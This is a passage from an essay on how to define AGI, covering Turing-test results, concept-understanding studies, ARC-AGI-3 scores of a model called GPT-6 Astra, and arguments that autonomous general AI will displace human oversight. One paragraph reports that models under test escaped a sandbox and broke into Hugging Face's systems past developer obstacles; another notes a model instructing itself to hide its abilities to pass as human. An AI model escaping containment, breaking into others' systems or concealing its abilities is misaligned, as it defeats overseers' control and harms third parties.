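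The Finnish test has weaknesses too. Judges averaged only about five questions per game, the software gave the model the length of the human's answer, and 36 games are too few to rule out that judges had a modest ability to spot the machine. But the test addresses one doubt about the San Diego results. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do it. Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own instructions. It described a young Finnish adult who hesitates, forgets details and avoids lists, and that persona was good enough.

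These results contradict Landgrebe and Smith's first premise, at least for typed conversation. A language model is a mathematical model, and people could not reliably tell its replies from a person's. Their reasons for the premise also look weaker now:

- The software gives the model the conversation so far along with each new message, so a remark from the third round is still available in the seventh. The model doesn't know Jack's private memories, but neither does Mary, and she can still talk to him.
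- Models can take part in conversations that nobody has had before, so they do not need an example of every kind. Landgrebe and Smith also thought that training by reward could not work because no machine could score a conversation. Developers solved this by asking people which of two replies they preferred and training another model to predict the answers.
- Transcripts do not record how people interpret a remark, but those interpretations affect what people say next. Text therefore contains indirect evidence of them, and two people who know each other only by letter have nothing more to go on.

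The typed tests leave part of Landgrebe and Smith's standard untested because they do not cover speech, sight or conversations of unlimited length. Landgrebe and Smith also say that machines lack a body and intentions of their own. Even if that is true, a system evidently needs neither to hold a convincing typed conversation.

Passing the test is still weak evidence of general intelligence. In San Diego, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts relied on the other party's lack of knowledge, because they expected an AI to know more than a person. ChatGPT 5.2's instructions to itself included a warning against "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly". If a system has to hide its abilities to pass, the result doesn't show how much it can do. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness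 rather than intelligence.

The test's result also depends on what judges believe about machines. Sixteen of the Finnish judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human, across 23 rounds. They were right in two of these and wrong in 15, usually because the model had written the colloquial answer. Segersven and Henttonen therefore treat the test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular group. They cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not discuss fear convincingly.

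### What "conceptual" adds to fluency

Someone can write smoothly about a subject without understanding it. The word "conceptual" in the definition of AGI asks for more than fluency, and the verb "borrow" shows what that involves:

- Stable meaning: "borrow" means the same thing throughout a conversation, whether the speaker is defining it or describing a case.
- Combination: someone who knows what libraries and kayaks are can understand "kayak library" on first hearing it.
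- Inference: if Ana has borrowed Ben's umbrella, Ben still owns it and Ana should give it back.
- Application to new cases: a speaker can consider whether someone who copies a friend's computer file has borrowed it.

These abilities usually go together in people, but a language model can have one without another. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When they asked it to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly said, when asked, that the words did not rhyme.

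Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed visitors to the Russian countryside. They argue that an examiner can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A well-chosen set of questions, which they call a keystone, catches all the usual human misunderstandings. But if a model can misunderstand the concept in some other way, it may answer every one of those questions correctly and still go wrong elsewhere.

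They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, treating a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave them three kinds of task with the concepts they had defined correctly, and calculated a failure rate for each:

| Task | Failure rate | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 27% of answers wrong, since 1 on this scale equals guessing |
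| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% wrong |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% wrong |

This is good evidence that a model's correct definition of a concept does little to show whether it can use the concept. It is weaker evidence that models differ from people, because students also learn definitions they cannot apply, which is why exams include exercises. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, though Humanity's First Exam found in November 2026 that even the best models were still inconsistent on questions people find easy.

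*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) tested how consistently people and GPT-3 organised concepts across several tasks, such as listing an object's features and rating how similar two objects are. People's answers revealed much the same structure whatever the task, but the structure of GPT-3's answers in one task could account for less than half of the variation in another. The model seemed to organise the same concepts differently depending on how the researchers asked about them.

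### Whether models organise concepts as people do

Researchers can also compare concepts without asking for definitions, by asking which of three objects is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object affects which similarities matter between the other two. Tomato and milk belong together if the third object is a table, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, milk and wine may belong together as drinks. With enough of these choices, researchers can work out which properties people use to compare things.

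In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million such choices from AI models, covering 1,854 objects. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which worked from text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which could also process images. The choices were compared with a human dataset of the same size, which came from 12,340 people according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025).

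Du and colleagues described each object with 66 numbers, chosen so that objects a model tended to pair had similar numbers. They did not decide in advance what the numbers should represent, but many had an obvious meaning, such as how closely an object was related to animals or whether it had a fine-grained pattern. The resulting map of objects resembled the human one and matched activity in several areas of the human brain. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' concepts are "not identical" to people's but have fundamental similarities. The models that could process images made more human-like choices than those that could not (Xinhua, 2025).

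No model could match human judgments perfectly, because people disagree with each other. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) puts the ceiling at about 68%, based on how often people agree on which of three items is the odd one out. Predictions from the language model Llama 3 fell below that ceiling. Guessing would give 33%.

Anthropic found evidence of a different kind in 2025 by examining the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, became active in all three languages. The model then answered in the language of the question. This suggests that it had some concept of smallness separate from any word for it.

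Other work has found a clearer difference between models and people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) revisited classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted into 34 categories. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues then used a standard algorithm to group similar items, based on the lists of numbers that more than 40 models use to represent them.

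The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. But they matched human ratings of typicality poorly, with correlations below 0.2 for most models.

Shani and colleagues explain the difference as a trade-off between simplicity and detail. They score a set of categories with the formula

L = complexity + β × distortion

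where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is. With eight animals in two groups of four, naming the group halves the possibilities, which is one bit. Four groups of two would give two bits. Distortion measures how much the items within each group differ, and β sets how much that matters. Small groups have low distortion but high complexity, so a good set of categories has to balance the two.

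The models' groups scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress information aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" detail that helps them adapt to new situations. But the method may explain part of the gap. The sorting algorithm chooses groups to minimise distortion, so its groups should do well on a formula that penalises distortion. People's categories also have to be useful for cooking, hunting and arguing, and the formula doesn't measure that usefulness.

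In the same study, Word2Vec and GloVe, simple systems from the early 2010s that represent each word as a list of numbers, matched the human categories about as well as many modern language models. Neither system can answer a question. Human-like categories are therefore poor evidence of general intelligence, because a system can acquire them just by learning which words tend to appear near each other. The ability to apply a concept correctly to a new case is much better evidence.

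### Whether words need grounding in perception

According to the grounding objection, a word has meaning only if it connects to something beyond other words. A language model learns "hot" from sentences about hot things, not by touching them as a child does. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that language needs a body is a strong version of this view.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding*, tested the objection directly. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words the way people had in earlier studies. Some questions did not mention the senses, such as how exciting the idea of a flower is. Others concerned the senses or bodily movement, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or using their torso.

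Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model's ratings resembled a person's as closely as another person's did. Across the four models, this was true in 16 of 28 comparisons for questions that did not mention the senses, 4 of 24 for questions about the senses and 2 of 20 for questions about movement. So models seem to learn a lot from text about how exciting a flower is, less about its smell and very little about how people handle it. Models also trained on images did better on questions about vision.

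This supports a moderate version of the objection, that some parts of human concepts are hard to learn from text. It does not show that text gives words no meaning. People also learn a great deal from words alone. The futurist David Wood (2026) published, with approval, a ChatGPT answer that gives black holes and ancient Rome as examples. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented colours much as sighted people do. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the experiment, likewise describes both language and direct experience as ways to acquire concepts.

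Text also contains more information about perception than the objection implies. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* cites work that recovered the relative positions of colours from inside language models. According to *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, the numbers a language model produces for a caption can help predict brain activity in someone looking at the picture. People wrote the text after seeing the world, and what they wrote preserves some of the world's structure.

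The objection also applies less and less to actual systems, since many now process images and sound, and agents can observe the results of their actions. For example, a robot that has dropped cups and seen them break has some grounding for the word "fragile".

John Searle's Chinese Room is a more radical objection. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but produces perfect Chinese answers by following rules for manipulating the symbols. He argued that a computer running a program understands no more than this person does. The usual reply is that the person is only part of a system, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though the person does not, just as a brain understands sentences that no single neuron does. Testing the room's abilities cannot settle the dispute, because Searle stipulated that its answers were perfect. A definition of AGI based on abilities can therefore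 leave the dispute open.

### General intelligence without language

Goertzel and Pennachin argued in 2007 that conversation is "only a sufficient, but not a necessary criterion" for AGI. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a millimetre-long worm with 302 neurons would meet this definition by reproducing in a compost heap.

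The worm shows that the definition is too loose, but excluding it doesn't require a language criterion. It copes with compost but would fail at almost anything else, so a requirement for generality would be enough to exclude it.

New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs and use them to pull insects from holes. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that animals act on instinct is a poor description of an animal that makes a tool to fit a job. Some human patients who have lost almost all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, so at least some abstract thought can continue without language.

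An AGI might also think in ways quite unlike ours. For example, the theorem that certain flexible agents must contain a world model doesn't require them to have words. A system that designs proteins might sort them by properties that have no name in any human language, and translating its concepts into ours could make it worse at designing them.

Intelligence therefore doesn't require language, but *general* intelligence does if "general" means "across the things people do", as Chollet proposed, because people teach, negotiate and draw up contracts in words. A system that could do none of this would lack a very large part of that range. But on this view language belongs in the definition for the same reason as arithmetic or planning, and doesn't need a separate mention.

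The better reason to mention language separately is that it lets people use such a system. A person can give the system a new goal in one sentence, add a condition halfway through and ask what went wrong. This also gives it a commercial advantage. For this purpose, the system has to apply words to new cases roughly as the speaker would, but it doesn't have to pass as human or organise its concepts as people do. If the chess club's secretary asks for a quiet hall, the system can represent "quiet" in any way that leads it to rule out places like a room above a nightclub.

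## Whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model designed to work directly inside other software instead of telling a person what to do next. OpenAI president Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and said he thought OpenAI would cross most people's threshold with Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

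Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X three days after the launch that "AGI has arrived." He had a commercial reason to say so. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, had also reported Huang saying much the same in March, so it is hard to treat Astra as the model that crossed his threshold.

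Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research body with its own conference and journal, examined both claims in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test, so it compared Astra with tests researchers had already proposed. The dispute centred on one of these tests, ARC-AGI-3.

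### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The third version of Chollet's puzzles consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that a system plays without instructions. It has to try actions to see what they do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. As in the earlier versions, facts from a model's training data are of little use.

A high score requires efficiency as well as success. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public to play. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it, and a system loses points if it needs more. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

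Earlier in 2026, the best models could barely play the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, both on the same set of games.

The difference comes from the harness. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. If it records an action but not the reason for it, it has to work out the plan again on the next turn. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

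OpenAI had noticed this problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

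Astra's results follow the same pattern. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none". This suggests that a fuller record of the game helps a great deal, and that extra reasoning partly makes up for a less complete record.

OpenAI naturally prefers the higher score, but its argument is fair. It uses the same settings in its own products, and the human testers did not forget their thoughts after each move. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare companies like for like, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to manage with notes alone. Since an agent is a model and a harness together, the 99.9% score is the better measure of whether an existing system can handle unfamiliar games. The 62.7% score shows that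 Astra is much worse at deciding what to write down than at playing.

Astra's notes are also consistent with the theorem that certain flexible agents must contain a world model. Astra recorded each game's objects and rules in a shorthand it invented, writing "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", for example, for a series of planned changes. When another harness let it run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, then added the rules of combat, modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

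With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. But the measure counts only experience within the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, and Astra's training was vast. Joscha Bach, a researcher who promoted AGI early on, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less. Using games that need little prior knowledge weakens this objection but does not remove it, because a model may have learned from many old games how to explore new ones.

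ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a full score would not prove AGI, and it is "not claiming" that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules, definite and unchanging goals, and predictable outcomes, while much ordinary work has none of these. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test measures one specific part of general intelligence. He was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra could not.

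### Other tests, and the Marcus–Brundage bet

The AGI Society's comparison covers much more than games. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated office work. These percentages are not directly comparable, since one test may be harder than another, but they make it difficult to describe Astra as equally capable at everything done on a computer.

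Some of the older proposed tests require a robot. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which a language model without a body cannot attempt. The AGI Society relies on results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test.

The AGI Society also warns against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluid flow. OpenAI says a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. Independent experts had not yet examined the proof when the AGI Society wrote. Even if the proof is correct, it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

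Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a bet. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, sort the tasks into three levels of difficulty:

- Ordinary adults: follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learn almost any new video game within hours.
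- Experts: write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- The most capable people: write Pulitzer-standard books, write Oscar-standard screenplays, make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. A panel of judges will decide. The rules allow some tailoring to each task, with around $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of effort, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

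The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system that did all of them would still lose the bet unless it also did two of the hardest four. Nearly every human would fail. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from a consultancy, similarly objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. So although success would be good evidence of AGI, as Marcus and Brundage say, failure would be poor evidence against it.

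In a post quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote at Astra's launch that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That now looks too strict for at least some of them. ARC-AGI-3 is close to a direct test of learning new video games, although its games are simpler than commercial ones. Bigio and Sanders describe GPT-5.6 Sol completing a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. Astra's work on the proposed Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the mathematical task, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. Success on the literary tasks will depend heavily on the judges' taste.

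Astra was also not OpenAI's most capable model in September 2026, since the company described the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof as stronger. Deciding whether Astra meets the definition therefore doesn't quite settle whether the best AI of the time did.

### The argument that AGI had already arrived

Seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing language models were already AGI. Their essay was titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they define general intelligence by breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within those areas).

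Much of their argument concerns what general intelligence does not require:

- Perfection. People have false memories and biases, so a model's errors do not disqualify it either.
- Mastery of everything. No individual person can do every mental task.
- Similarity to humans. The human brain is only one way of building a mind.
- Superhuman ability. Few people ever make a revolutionary discovery.

They also deny that general intelligence requires a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people did not consider him less intelligent because of it.

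They then judge machines the way they think people judge each other, using three levels of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific work. They conclude that leading models had reached the first two levels, which is all they would require of a person. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

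The comparison with individual people is the best part of the argument. It rules out tests that almost everyone would fail, such as the Marcus–Brundage bet if someone treated it as a minimum requirement. The argument from human error is weaker, because a machine can have one ability without the others that go with it in people. If a machine can solve olympiad problems but cannot count the objects in a picture, its olympiad result is weaker evidence of its other abilities than a person's would be.

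In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the related objection that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. They give the example of pigeons that learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could do this with new pictures, but that did not show they could reason about people. A model that can give the right answer in a test might still fail when conditions change slightly.

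Their most useful evidence is an experiment on news sources. Language models and people often agreed on how reliable a source was. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold judgment, while the models usually gave a confident verdict, even when the uncertainty was flagged in the input. This matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent may act on an overconfident answer before a user can notice the problem.

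In their reply, they also describe AI's mathematical results as recombinations of existing techniques applied to fairly obscure problems, a description that is already out of date. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that figure depends on how fast businesses adopt AI as well as on what it can do, so it is weak evidence about whether a system is general.

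The larger gap in the *Nature* argument, measured against the two-ability definition, is independence. Chen and colleagues accept that AI systems are becoming more autonomous but say this does not contribute to their intelligence. Their argument therefore supports the claim that the systems have breadth and language, but leaves open whether they can do anything without a person to ask the questions and check the answers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set, judge and correct their work.

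The date of arrival also depends on which ability matters most. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that predicting the next word requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model that can do it can attempt almost anything a person can describe. On that view, the first large language models were general but not very good, and everything since has been an improvement in performance. Ben Goertzel was less impressed after using Astra. He told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. However, a system that could do what Goertzel can do, and do it faster, would more than meet most definitions of AGI.

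### Uneven abilities and unreliable answers

A profile of separate abilities can show weaknesses that a single verdict hides. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence tests. It divides general intelligence into ten areas worth 10% each, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. These were the scores of OpenAI's leading models of 2023 and 2025:

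| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

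These scores are out of date, but the profile is still informative. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but none for storing new long-term memories, so a person with the same profile could pass a difficult exam but would not remember taking it the next morning.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving the ten areas equal weight. A system that couldn't store new memories could still score 90% if it were perfect at everything else, yet it would begin every day like a new employee. Reynolds asks whether such a system is generally intelligent, and says that very long inputs and lookups in outside stores gave models only the appearance of lasting memory.

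"Faking" seems too harsh, since people also rely on diaries and filing cabinets. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write things down had worked far better than anyone would have expected. But notes are not a full substitute for memory, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 fell by more than a third when it had only its notes.

A total score of 100% would not establish that a system is independent either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition leaves out autonomous action and does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough. A very good chatbot could therefore be an AGI by this standard even if it could not book a hall for a chess club on its own.

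Even a system with a high total can be unreliable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe language models as sensitive to how a user words a request and inconsistent outside carefully prepared tests. Their reply doesn't mention Astra, so it is weaker evidence about the newest systems.

Inconsistency matters more for independence than for conversation, because small error rates add up over a long job. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are random. It has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake, but only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred. Real agents do better than this when they notice and correct their mistakes, and worse when they don't.

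### Whether the question has an answer

Several critics think it is a mistake to ask whether Astra or any other system is AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term creates an illusion of agreement, because researchers and companies use it for different goals and so never have to settle which goals are worth pursuing. The paper recommends naming specific goals instead.

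Emily Bender and Alex Hanna go further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard even "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term for a collection of unrelated technologies, and they distrust the idea of general intelligence because of its roots in IQ testing and its racist uses. Milton Mueller (2025), who studies internet governance, calls AGI a myth that distracts governments from the specific uses of computing they could regulate.

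Huang's post illustrates their concern, because without a definition no observation could show that he was wrong. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that even OpenAI's definitions have this problem. She points out that defining AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans" leaves open which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools. She concludes that Astra has not achieved AGI because nobody has a stable enough definition to judge it by. Strictly, though, the lack of a definition only justifies withholding judgment.

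*The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, gives the complaint a more formal basis by arguing that a system is general only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a list of tasks and how much each one counts. Two of Astra's scores show how much the choice of distribution can matter. Astra's average would be about 92% if nine-tenths of the tasks resembled FrontierMath and one-tenth resembled AutomationBench, but 47% if the proportions were reversed.

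Someone has to choose which tasks count, as with the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula. The question of whether the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition then has an answer. "Healthy" is also relative, since an athlete and a ninety-year-old need different things from their bodies, but doctors can still diagnose a broken leg.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, answers the charge that AGI is vague by comparing it to a destination whose boundary becomes unclear only as you get close. A driver two hundred miles from London knows which way to go and knows that they haven't arrived. In the suburbs, passengers may disagree about whether they have reached London, but this doesn't mean that London doesn't exist. Similarly, nobody in 2010 thought that a chess program or a search engine was AGI under any of the definitions now in use. Those definitions led to different conclusions about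 existing systems only when the systems could do a large part of what people do.

Irving's reply explains why the term could have been useful for so long without a precise meaning. But the boundary being vague does not mean that AI has crossed it. A vague term is also less useful to people who have to act on a precise answer, such as the parties to a contract that depends on whether a company has built AGI.

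### Applying the two-ability definition

The evidence is much better for some parts of independence and language than for others. On independence, Astra can operate ordinary programs through the screen, so it no longer needs a special connection to each one. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also looking for food and booking a tennis court. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. On the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects, Astra's work matched a professional's only about a fifth of the time.

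Some of the clearest evidence of independence comes from security risks. Axios reports that OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was helping the models, and they had to get past obstacles their developers had set up to stop them. OpenAI also rated Astra as potentially able to find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

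Astra shows a small sign of flexibility in its use at OpenAI. Over the year, staff had written detailed instructions to show earlier models how to do particular jobs. Brockman told Stratechery that a number of these instructions now make Astra's work worse, because it can find better methods itself. He gave no figures, but this is a considerable change from Deep Blue, which could not play a new game unless its engineers reworked it.

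The best AI agents of late 2026 meet the definition for work that a person could do at a computer, because the definition sets no standard of competence. They act without help on many kinds of task, cope with at least some situations that are new to them, and can be directed in ordinary language. They do not meet a stricter definition that requires them to be as reliable as a skilled adult across most of that work. A language model that only operates a computer also falls well short of a definition that includes physical work, as Gubrud's did in 1997.

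| Part of the definition | What the evidence shows | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Acts independently | Agents complete many computer tasks without help, but Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and matched professionals on about a fifth of freelance projects | Yes as an ability, but not dependably |
| Acts flexibly in new situations | Astra scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games when its harness kept its reasoning, and 62.7% with notes alone; the games have fixed rules and goals | Yes in bounded settings; less certain in open-ended ones |
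| Handles many kinds of task | One model can do mathematics, programming, office work and research, with uneven results; it has no body | Yes for work at a computer; no for physical work |
| Communicates in ordinary language | People often cannot tell a model from a person in typed conversation | Yes |
| Uses words for concepts that it can apply to new cases | Models from 2024 and early 2025 often misapplied concepts that they had defined correctly, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe models as sensitive to wording | Partly; there is little direct evidence about the newest models |

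## The case that general, independent AI will dominate

The prediction that AGI will become the dominant form of AI contains two claims: that systems that act for themselves will displace systems that only advise people, and that general systems will displace specialised ones. An argument can support one claim without supporting the other. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes two arguments for independence, one about speed and one about ability. The main argument for generality is about cost. Another argument, about language, concerns how easily a system can join in work that people already do.

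### People as the bottleneck

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and a person does 20 of them. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, 80 hours of work shrink to 48 minutes, but the person still needs 20 hours. The whole job now takes 20.8 hours, so it is only about 4.8 times faster. The general formula is:

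speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the person's share of the original time and k is how many times faster AI does the rest. When h is 0.2, the speed-up cannot exceed 5, however fast the AI becomes.

Gwern uses the law to argue that agents will replace tools. For example, if a person causes half the delay in a share-trading algorithm's decisions, a better algorithm can at most double the speed. That limit would be a severe disadvantage where firms compete over microseconds. The incentive to replace the person also grows as the AI improves. The table shows this for a person who does 20% of a job, assuming that AI could speed up the person's part as much as the rest.

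| How much faster AI works | Speed-up with the person | Speed-up without the person | Gain from replacing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 | 2 | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 10 | 2.8 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 100 | 21 times |
| 1,000 times | Just under 5 | 1,000 | 201 times |

The person barely slows the company down when the AI is slow, but if the AI were very fast, the company might accept a replacement that did the person's part noticeably worse, because the gain in speed would outweigh many mistakes.

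Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, apply the same reasoning to AI research in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper quotes a report from Anthropic that sessions of its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. On that figure, even an infinitely fast Claude would shorten a session by only a fifth, while removing the waits would make the session five times faster. But the figure probably overstates the drawback of involving people, since an idle session costs little and an engineer can keep several going at once.

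People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. He expects supervisors in other fields to lose their skills too, like drivers who follow satellite navigation without thinking.

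*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives more evidence for this. It cites the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. People who have to approve one request after another from an AI agent stop reading them closely. Even experienced programmers assume that an agent's code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues still want people to supervise agents, and they want developers to design agents that help people stay alert, for example by adding deliberate pauses.

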